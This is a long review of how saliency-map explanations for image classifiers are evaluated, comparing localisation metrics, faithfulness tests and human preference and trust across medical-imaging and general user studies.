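In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) compared physicians' ratings with metrics for both plausibility and faithfulness. Only 5% of the 102 papers they reviewed on explaining AI for medical images included both metrics and an evaluation by physicians.

One study tested saliency maps for a network that uses four types of MRI scan of the same brain to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower-grade or high-grade. The network is right about 88% of the time. Six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, saw maps from 16 methods and rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement.

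The surgeons did not give the four types of scan equal weight. One reported spending 90% of the time on T1C, a scan made with a contrast agent. Another comment concerned a map that marked the tumour very well on FLAIR, a different type of scan. It got 75 out of 100, because the surgeon wanted it to give priority to T1C. To take account of this, Jin and colleagues designed a weighted version of energy share:

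$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, e_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here $e_m$ is the map's energy share on scan type $m$, and $\varphi_m$ is a Shapley value that measures how much the tumour on that type of scan contributes to the network's accuracy. The score mixes plausibility with faithfulness, because people annotate the region but the weights come from the network. The weighting did not help to predict the surgeons' ratings, which correlated at 0.43 with both this score and ordinary energy share, and at 0.26 with IoU.

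Jin and colleagues also tested faithfulness in two ways. The removal test, a version of deletion, measures how much more the network's accuracy falls when the parts of the scan that a map marks as important are removed than when random parts are. The other test used synthetic scans on which the shape of the tumour always matched the label on T1C but only 70% of the time on FLAIR. The trained network was right 99% of the time when only the T1C shape matched the label and never when only the FLAIR shape did, so it relied on T1C. The score on this test is therefore a map's energy share on the T1C scan alone. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

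| Method | Surgeons' rating (0–1) | Energy share | IoU | Removal test | Synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
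| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The surgeons' favourite, SmoothGrad, came second to last of the 16 methods on the synthetic scans. LIME did best on the removal test but had one of the lowest ratings. Grad-CAM, the best method on chest X-rays, had the lowest rating, the lowest energy share and the lowest score on the synthetic scans. Across the methods, average ratings correlate at about 0.3 with energy share and with the synthetic test, −0.1 with IoU and −0.2 with the removal test. With 16 methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant, so these results don't show that any of the measures predicts which methods surgeons like.

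The ratings are too noisy for a firmer conclusion. They seem to cover only two scans, one the network graded correctly and one it got wrong. The surgeons also hardly agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Jin and colleagues then asked whether a plausible map is a sign of a correct answer. Using their weighted score as a stand-in for physicians' judgement, they found a significant difference between right and wrong answers for 12 of the 16 methods. But the scores overlapped so much that they doubt a physician would notice. (A score that correlates at only 0.43 with ratings is also a poor stand-in for them.)

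### What maps did for diagnoses

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons first graded each scan on their own, then could revise their grade after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map.

| What the surgeons had seen | Average accuracy |
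|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and AI's answer | 87.7% |
| Scan, AI's answer and map | 88.5% |

The AI's answer helped the surgeons significantly, but adding the map made no detectable difference (p = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88% of the scans, so a surgeon who copied every answer would have done about as well as the surgeons who saw maps. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the surgeons' answers becoming more like the AI's. They chose SmoothGrad as the most faithful of 16 methods, but it did poorly on the synthetic scans, so another method might have helped more.

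The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how well each map agreed with their own judgement. In four examples from the paper, the average ratings were 7.27 and 3.13 when the AI's answer was correct, and 4.13 and 6.65 when it was wrong. These examples show that a wrong answer can come with a convincing map, but not how often this happens, because Jin and colleagues chose them to illustrate every combination of correct or wrong answer and high or low rating. Jin and colleagues also question the official grade for the scan with the 6.65 rating, so the AI may have been right about that one.

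A map that marks a glioma can hardly help a surgeon catch a wrong grade, because the evidence for either grade is in the tumour and the map looks equally reasonable with both. Jin and colleagues explain the null result similarly: the maps did not describe the clinical features that would have helped the surgeons spot a mistake.

Location is more informative when the question is whether a disease is present at all. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% with an AI that gave no explanations and 83.8% with one that did. The disease detection rate was 90.4% in both groups. If that rate is the share of diseased lungs that the radiologists recognised, the whole gain came from healthy lungs, where the false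 alarm rate fell from about 32% to 23%. The explanations may have let radiologists look at the suspicious spot and see that there was no lesion.

A team led from Johns Hopkins University ran a randomised experiment that examined correct and incorrect advice separately. The participants were 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI, and the advice was wrong for two of them. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

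| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped significantly when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they made results slightly worse, but not significantly. With about 430 answers, the margin of error is at least 8 points, so the boxes could have done substantial harm. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

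The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is high when physicians quickly align their diagnosis with the advice. Boxes increased this trust by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians did not rate the advice as significantly more useful with boxes, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the gain in accuracy or the risk from greater trust in wrong advice.

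This AI was fictional, and three radiologists had made the boxes to imitate an accurate system. The boxes therefore could not be faithful to any model, so the experiment shows how plausible marks on an X-ray affect physicians regardless of faithfulness.

### Does agreement with the physician create trust?

Explanations often increase the trust that physicians report. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found a significant increase, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In one of these studies, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but such answers do not show whether the AI deserved more trust.

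There is some evidence that matching clinical reasoning matters. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews about three kinds of explanation for an AI that determines how far a cancer has spread. The kind closest to clinical reasoning created the strongest trust but also took more mental effort. Another kind let users check individual lesions, but not the logic behind the overall stage. It raised their confidence when it agreed with what the radiologist saw and lowered it when it exposed a mistake, as an explanation should.

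Where researchers have measured how closely an AI's reasons match clinicians' reasons, the match was only weakly related to trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features that clinicians and an AI gave as reasons for their diagnoses. On 871 images where both had reached the same diagnosis, the overlap correlated with the clinicians' trust at 0.087, which explains less than 1% of the variance in trust. The study measured overlap between named features, not between regions of the image. Clinicians may also have little need to compare reasons once they agree with the AI on the diagnosis, so the effect could be larger when they disagree.

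### The dispute over plausibility

Many researchers treat agreement with clinical knowledge as the test of a good medical saliency map. *BrainFusionNet* (2026) defines correct explanations of a brain tumour classifier as those that highlight tumour regions consistent with expert knowledge. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) measures the overlap between Grad-CAM++ maps and tumour outlines, and reports three radiologists' ratings of their trust in the prediction and the clarity of the explanation. It treats the overlap as a direct measure of how well the model's focus matches the tumour, an assumption that holds only if the maps are faithful to the model.

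The best argument for plausibility is that physicians have no other way to check an AI's answer on the spot. They can't run a deletion test on a patient's scan, but they know where a tumour or a fracture should be. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, an article about the work of Saporta and colleagues, explains that the maps are appealing because they could show a physician whether the AI looks at the same areas as a human reader or at irrelevant spots. Physicians seem to want this, since five of the six neurosurgeons in the 2022 study said they would look at a map to verify the AI's decision. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds that plausible explanations are easier to interpret and more likely to be accepted. The gains on chest X-rays also support this view, at least for tasks that depend largely on location.

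Opponents reply that a plausible map can make a mistake look justified. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), measuring whether explanations agree with prior knowledge provides no useful information about a model's mechanism, because that knowledge is independent of the model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) considers both plausibility and faithfulness desirable but warns that a plausible, unfaithful explanation can deceive users about how a model works.

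The strongest evidence for the opponents is that boxes not produced by any model increased physicians' simple trust in wrong advice. Jin and colleagues observed in 2022 that doctors tended to assume a map was completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked. They concluded that evaluations should put faithfulness first, but that plausibility is still useful if it indicates whether the AI is right. The same three researchers went further in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023).

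Researchers can also be misled when they choose between methods. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* scored maps of chest X-rays with a version of the insertion test. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random map, which scored 0.683. The paper advises caution about the metric because the scores conflict with the researchers' visual impression that Grad-CAM's maps were more focused. The metric may well be flawed, since tests on partly hidden images often are, but an attractive map isn't evidence of a flaw in the metric.

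Much of the dispute comes from using plausibility for two purposes. A physician can use it as a sign of whether the AI is right, and a developer can use it as a target when choosing a saliency method. Let $a$ be the probability that a map looks plausible when the AI is right, and $b$ the probability when it is wrong. Seeing a plausible map changes the odds that the AI is right as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{plausible})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{plausible})} = \frac{a}{b}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

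If an AI is right 88% of the time, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, it is right 94% of the time when the map looks plausible and 71% when it does not. A physician who re-examines every scan with an implausible map would re-examine 60% of the AI's mistakes. If the developer switched to a method whose maps nearly always mark the lesion, so that $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.9$, localisation scores and ratings would both rise, but the physician would re-examine only 10% of the mistakes.

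Physicians can reasonably judge an AI by the plausibility of its maps if $a$ is well above $b$, but developers who select maps for plausibility may eliminate that difference. The 2024 glioma study collected the right kind of data to estimate both numbers, because surgeons rated a map for every scan, but with only three wrong answers among the 25 scans, any estimate of $b$ would be very uncertain.

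## New methods reported to win on both localisation and preference

Some of the most favourable evidence for localisation metrics comes from papers that propose a saliency method. These papers often report that the new method beats its rivals on automatic scores and that people prefer it. However, only one of four such papers from 2026 measured both localisation and preference. Two measured preference but not localisation, and one measured localisation but asked people to interpret the maps instead of choosing among them.

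### Regions that follow the picture's colours

One common version of SHAP for images gets its regions by cutting rectangles in half. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, let the picture determine the regions. Their program starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions that are most alike in colour, with a preference for small, compact results. Read backwards, the merges form a tree in which every region $T$ splits into two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$. If the pixels in $Q$ are already visible, the value of a pixel $i$ in $T_1$ is

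$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

This averages the pixel's value when the other part is visible and when it is hidden. For a picture that splits into a boat and water, it gives the Shapley values from the earlier example, 0.15 and 0.65. The program keeps splitting the most important region until it has run the classifier a fixed number of times, such as 1,000.

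The paper's two localisation metrics are based on the IoU between the object's outline and the highest-scoring fraction $q$ of pixels, computed for every $q$. AU-IoU is the area under the resulting curve, and max-IoU is its highest point. ShapBPT was at or near the top on both metrics for 574 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly, and only Grad-CAM had similar scores. ShapBPT also did well on deletion and insertion.

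In one experiment, Rashid and colleagues avoided the usual objection to localisation metrics by replacing the classifier with a formula that outputs the share of the object's pixels still visible. The pixels inside the object's outline are therefore the model's evidence by definition. ShapBPT beat the rectangle version at every budget they compared.

In the user study, 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning ranked four maps of a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench from most to least helpful for understanding the model's prediction.

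| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

A Friedman test, which checks whether the methods' ranks differ at all, gave p = 0.0002. In pairwise comparisons, ShapBPT's lead was significant at the 5% level against the rectangle version (p = 0.00008), but not against Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) or LIME (p = 0.092). The published test statistic is 19.56, but 80 independent rankings would have given about 51, so Rashid and colleagues probably combined each person's four rankings before testing. That is the more careful choice. However, the study used only four photographs, so no test on these data can show that the result would hold for others.

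Grad-CAM's localisation scores were similar to ShapBPT's, but participants ranked ShapBPT first more often. They said they liked its crisp, clean maps, and Rashid and colleagues say the IoU scores do not seem to capture Grad-CAM's blurriness. If the preference is real, it depends partly on something these localisation metrics do not measure.

### Preference without a localisation metric

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) builds its regions from brightness. At each brightness level, a program finds the connected areas that are darker or lighter than that level and fills their holes. The resulting shapes nest inside one another, like a pupil inside an eye. Kernel SHAP then estimates each shape's contribution to the prediction, and a pixel's value in the heatmap is the sum of the contributions of all the shapes that contain it. The program also labels shapes by size and geometry,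 so it can report, for example, that a prediction depends mainly on a large elongated structure.

The automatic scores are deletion and insertion, which are not localisation metrics. Averaged over three networks on ImageNet, MorphoSHAP scored 0.126 on deletion and 0.876 on insertion, compared with 0.175 and 0.792 for ShapBPT and 0.253 and 0.685 for Grad-CAM. The comparison is unfair because MorphoSHAP's curves advance by whole shapes. If the first of 20 shapes covers 40% of the picture, the first step restores 40% of the pixels, whereas a method scored pixel by pixel would have restored 5% at the same point on the curve.

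In the user study, 43 people each judged 20 photographs, which makes 860 trials, but the paper reports 976. Participants first saw one heatmap and the part of the photograph it marked, then answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four labels or "Not sure". They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with the rectangle version.

Prabhakaran and colleagues call this task forward simulation, but they scored answers against the photograph's class, not the network's output. They conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class, but their test (p < 0.01) shows only that the methods did not all perform equally. With about 240 answers per method, the differences between MorphoSHAP and both Grad-CAM and ShapBPT could be due to chance.

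Participants then saw the whole photograph, its label and all four heatmaps, and answered the question "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" MorphoSHAP got 60.1%, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%, and a chi-square test rejected an even split (p < 0.001). It is unclear how these percentages were calculated. They add up to about 100% without the rectangle version, which participants also saw, and participants could choose two maps per photograph. Grad-CAM was the least popular of the three methods, even though people named objects best from the pixels it marked.

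In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) keep the saliency method and change the network. They use adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it fail and tends to produce sparser gradient maps. They also add a filter that blurs the feature maps after an early layer. None of their metrics measures localisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the sparsity of plain gradient maps, measured with the Gini index, was 0.49 with ordinary training, 0.68 with adversarial training and 0.67 with the filter added. Faithfulness, measured with ROAD, was 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. The ordinarily trained network did best on one stability measure, which relates changes in the map to changes in the network's raw scores.

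The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements: "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
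| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with filter | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The paper reports p-values as low as $10^{-40}$, but a Wilcoxon test on 65 people cannot give a p-value below about $5\times10^{-20}$, even if they all rated in the same direction. Bhusal and colleagues must have treated each person's ratings as independent. The side-by-side choice is better evidence. If each participant chose once, the filter's lead over adversarial training alone has a p-value of about 0.01. But the filter added only 0.06 points to trust.

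The trust ratings also moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8% with adversarial training and the filter, so the network that people trusted more made about twice as many mistakes. (It was much more accurate on images altered to fool it, at 53.9% instead of 4.8%.)

### Localisation without preference

CLIP can produce a convincing map for something that is not in the picture. Asked about "sheep" in a photograph of a dog, it may highlight the dog. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the text encoder, which gives related words similar lists of numbers. The average cosine similarity between two ImageNet labels is 0.59. If $\theta$ is the angle between the lists for "dog" and "sheep", then

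$$t(\text{sheep}) = \cos\theta\; t(\text{dog}) + t_{\perp}$$

where $t_{\perp}$ is the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". Many saliency methods are roughly linear in $t$, so the map for "sheep" contains a faint copy of the map for "dog". Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, compares the word with a dictionary of related concepts. It subtracts what the word shares with the most similar concept, repeats this with others, and makes the map from the remainder.

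The four automatic scores, IoU, average precision, pixel accuracy and AUROC, are all localisation metrics. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlines, the average IoU for objects in the picture rose from 48.2% to 51.6% over nine combinations of model and saliency method. AUROC, which measures how reliably the object's pixels score higher than background pixels and pixels in the map for an absent object, rose from 70.7% to 75.5%. The maps for absent objects overlapped the visible object about as much as before, with an IoU of 40.3% compared with 40.1%.

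The user study had 200 participants and 1,500 heatmaps, half of them made with the projection. Participants answered the question "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" and rated their confidence. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the explanation. Accuracy, confidence and trust all improved with the projection. The task tests whether people can identify the class from a heatmap, which is arguably more useful to know than which heatmap they like, but it does not measure preference.

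The projection had an advantage in the user study. The dictionary held only two objects from the photograph and one absent object, so it specified which confusions to remove. The unmodified maps did not use this information.

The changes that improved localisation may also have made the maps less faithful. CLIP's similarity score is itself linear in $t$, so the dog does raise the score for "sheep", and a map that marks the dog reflects that score correctly. The main dictionary also includes 15 things that often appear alongside each object, which for "boat" could well include water. Subtracting "water" would move the map towards the boat and raise its IoU even if CLIP relied on the water.

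### The four results together

| Study | Localisation metrics | What people did | Main result | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues | AU-IoU and max-IoU: similar to Grad-CAM, ahead of the rest | 20 people ranked maps by helpfulness | First in 51% of rankings, Grad-CAM in 33% | p = 0.079 against Grad-CAM |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | None | 43 people named objects, then chose the clearest and most accurate map | Naming: 89.7%, Grad-CAM 91.7%. Choice: 60.1%, ShapBPT 24.6% | Naming: p < 0.01 over all methods. Choice: p < 0.001 |
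| Bhusal and colleagues | None | 65 people rated sufficiency and trust, then chose a map | Chosen by 58%, adversarial training alone by 27% | Ratings: p < $10^{-10}$, from pooled ratings |
| Bilgiç and colleagues | IoU up 3.4 points, AUROC up 4.9 | 200 people said which class a map points to | Higher accuracy, confidence and trust | Tested by analysis of variance |

The MorphoSHAP study is also an outside test of ShapBPT. People again preferred ShapBPT to Grad-CAM, which makes the same result in ShapBPT's own study more believable. But ShapBPT's share of first choices fell from 51% in its own study to 25% in this one, where it was a comparison method.

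### Why agreement is likely in such papers

The instructions alone can make people's preferences agree with the metric. Prabhakaran and colleagues told participants to choose heatmaps that accurately mark the relevant pixels without being too broad, which amounts to judging overlap with the object, as with the animal photographs. The warning against broad maps also counts against Grad-CAM's soft blobs, although people in other studies were fairly tolerant of maps that extend beyond the object. ShapBPT's participants ranked maps by helpfulness, so they were freer to disagree with the metric.

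Researchers who propose a method can favour it even without bad faith, because they also choose the photographs and the rival methods. Photographs of distinct objects, such as a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign or a bench, suit a method that follows outlines. Researchers may also know the best settings for their own method better than those for its rivals, and a team whose volunteers disliked the new maps would have little reason to publish the study. When Kares and colleagues compared three methods that were not their own, they found no significant difference in satisfaction or trust, though each participant saw only one method.

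Localisation metrics and human preference are also more likely to agree when the difference between methods is large. People preferred ShapBPT most clearly over the rectangle version, which it also beat consistently on localisation. As with the artworks, a metric may be able to identify a poor method but not rank two good ones.

Crispness may raise both localisation scores and human preference. When Rashid and colleagues built the regions without using colour, max-IoU fell by 24% with the same classifier and the same number of runs. Much of ShapBPT's localisation therefore comes from edges in the photograph, and people liked its maps for being crisp. Snapping any saliency map to the nearest edges might raise its IoU and make people prefer it without adding information about the classifier.

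Other researchers should copy some of the controls. In the naming task, Prabhakaran and colleagues revealed an equal area of the photograph for every method, so no method gained by showing more, although that area was always the size of MorphoSHAP's top shape. Rashid and colleagues hid the methods' names and varied the order of the maps, and Bhusal and colleagues did not reveal which network a map came from. Bilgiç and colleagues compared each saliency method with a modified version of itself, which avoids weak rivals.

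### What a neutral test would need to show

A team with no method of its own should score maps for localisation and have people rank the same maps by preference. It should report how often people prefer the better-localised of two maps of the same photograph. If the true figure were 60%, the team would need about 200 photographs to distinguish it reliably from chance, however many people judged each pair. The photographs should be a random sample that includes the classifier's mistakes, and the team should fix the methods, settings and metrics before collecting any data.

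A simple experiment could measure the effect of instructions by giving half of the participants MorphoSHAP's criteria and asking the other half only which map better explains the prediction. If people preferred the better-localised maps only when told to look for relevant pixels, the agreement between localisation and preference would come from the instructions.

The team could separate localisation from crispness by averaging each Grad-CAM map within ShapBPT's regions, which would give it equally sharp edges. If people still chose the better-localised map, localisation metrics would be useful predictors of preference. The test should also include a classifier known to rely on the background, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow.

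## Whether the regions people favour are the ones the model used

To test whether people favour the regions a classifier relied on, researchers first need to identify those regions, which they can do in two ways. They can plant a cue in the training images and confirm that the network has learned to use it. The cue then serves as the annotated region, so a localisation metric measures faithfulness instead of plausibility, but only for artificial cases. Alternatively, they can hide or reveal parts of an image to see which parts the network's output depends on, as the deletion and insertion tests do. This works for any network, but the answers are less firm because the network may behave oddly on the altered images.

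### Planting the evidence

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on photographs in which every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could classify such photographs accurately by recognising either the animals or the backgrounds, so they tested it on the backgrounds alone. It still gave the label of the animal paired with each background 97% of the time.

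Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this kind of check into a score. Let $f(x)$ be the network's label for image $x$, $c$ the planted cue, and $j$ the label that the cue accompanied during training. The score is the probability that adding the cue switches the label to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big)$$

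A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and label.

Scoring a map can be difficult even when we know what evidence the model used. In the experiment with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from 15 methods with two masks, using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. The first mask marked the whole background evenly. The second weighted the background by the same method's map of the empty background. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.08 with the first mask and 0.98 with the second. Its map probably marks only a few background pixels, so it looks nothing like an even mask. But the second mask partly tests whether a method's own maps resemble each other, so a high score there is weaker evidence than it seems.

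### How much of the evidence a map has to mark

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer and colleagues invented both the model and the data. Their 200 participants saw curves of 200 points, which the model put in Class A if they contained a certain peak and in Class B if they contained a certain valley. The peak or valley was 30 points wide, and the rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so people could hardly find it unaided. A heatmap marked its location. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the marked stretch sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the real peak or valley.

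In this forward simulation task, participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. Unlike Colin and colleagues' participants, they also saw explanations during the test. The heatmap did not reveal the answer, because it looked the same for a peak and a valley. The IoU values in the table are calculated from the size of the shift.

| Correctness | IoU with the evidence | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI | Described the rule correctly |
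|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 69.0% | 59% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.74 | 62.5% | – | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 54.4% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.38 | 52.5% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did significantly worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference, which is unsurprising because the 70% group already scored close to what guessing would give.

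The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the curves right, while many others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 75% right. Participants therefore almost always needed a correct heatmap to understand, though many did not understand even with one.

The point at which people's understanding fell sharply may be specific to this task. The right half of a peak and the left half of a valley are both falling lines, so a heatmap that misses part of the evidence can make the two classes look alike. Half a dog's face, by contrast, is still recognisable as a dog. Still, people here were almost guessing when shown a map with an IoU of 0.54, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.5.

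People's ratings only partly reflected the loss of correctness. The share who agreed that they understood the AI fell by about 20 percentage points, a drop barely distinguishable from chance with 50 people per group. About four in ten still said they understood an AI that their group could hardly predict. When the heatmaps were fully correct, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict the AI better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 across the five statements they rated). In the groups with less correct heatmaps, most of these correlations were close to zero, so the ratings were a poor guide to how well people could predict the AI.

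Baer and colleagues used time series instead of images so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. If a saliency map were shifted off the dog in a photograph, ratings would probably fall further than with time series, but viewers would be reacting to the map's distance from the dog. They might react the same way if the map moved from the dog to a background that the network had used.

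### Whether people notice a faulty model

In a 2020 user study, Adebayo and colleagues had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells programs that recognise dog breeds. Participants saw photographs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the program for sale. The median rating for a normal network was 4 with plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network that relied on the background, the median was 2 with plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps and again 3 with integrated gradients.

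Participants rejected a network trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, mainly because they saw that it predicted the wrong breeds. The network that relied on the background presumably predicted the right ones, so only the maps could reveal its defect. Most participants said that the maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some recommended the network anyway. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using such maps. That seems slightly too harsh, since the median fell by two points with two of the three methods.

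These participants were right to distrust the network when its maps missed the dog. If they had been rating the maps instead, the same reaction would have led them to mark down a map for being faithful. Researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same reaction, depending on whether they ask people to rate the maps or the network.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a harder test in 2022. They told some of their 200 participants which kinds of misleading cue to look for and told the others nothing. The planted cues were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, concept activation scores or only the predictions. Concept activation scores measure how strongly a concept the user chose in advance affects a prediction. None of the explanations helped the unwarned participants. Among those who were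 warned, only concept activation scores helped, and only with the visible cues.

The saliency maps probably failed for two reasons. First, a map can mark a hospital tag only if the X-ray has one and the map is for the label that the tag accompanied. On images without the cue, maps of the faulty network did not reliably differ from maps of a normal one, so a person has to suspect the tag already to know which maps to look at. Second, the maps produced false alarms by marking cues that the network did not use. Tags and stripes have sharp edges, which many gradient methods pick up regardless of what the network has learned.

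This result doesn't contradict the husky experiment, in which most participants came to suspect the snow. Snow is easy to see and name, and everyone knows it is not part of a wolf. Few people would think of a slight blur in the background as a reason for a prediction.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou gave people with machine learning experience two tasks. In the first, participants compared a network that detects buses and trains with one that had wrongly learned to detect cars, vans and trucks, and decided which was more likely to be right. In the second, they predicted whether a network's answer would change if a block covering 36% of the photograph was blurred. They first studied 32 examples. Some participants saw saliency maps only for these examples, and others also saw them during the test.

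Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the experiment included an oracle, an artificial map designed to reveal the answer. The oracle used the same pattern of highlighting for most test images with the same answer, so it should show roughly the most a saliency map could help.

| Map | When people saw it | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
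| SmoothGrad | examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no result with maps differed significantly from the result without them. The closest to significance was a lower score with SmoothGrad maps throughout the first task (p = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083). However, the published percentages imply only about six people per group, so the experiment could have detected only very large effects. Even the oracle produced no significant gain, but people who saw it during the test scored 8 to 11 points higher than people without maps, and a larger study might confirm that difference.

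Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately. This was true only for the oracle in the first task, where 5 of 12 people noticed that one network reacted to cars, compared with 1 of 6 without maps. In the second task, blurring the photograph did not change the network's negative answers. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The maps apparently distracted people from the simplest pattern. One person who saw Grad-CAM maps concluded that the network looks for "streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

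### Testing human attention maps on the model

Researchers can also run deletion and insertion tests on maps that come from people. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with attention maps based on eye movements. For image classification, they used 144 ImageNet photographs that people had either named or explained. For object detection, 49 people searched one set of 160 driving scenes for cars, trucks and buses, and 27 people searched a second set.

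Their deletion test filled the removed pixels with random colours, and their insertion test started from a black canvas. The researchers scored deletion by how far the network's output dropped, so larger values are better on both tests here. For the detectors, the altered area could not exceed the total area of the boxes the detector had drawn.

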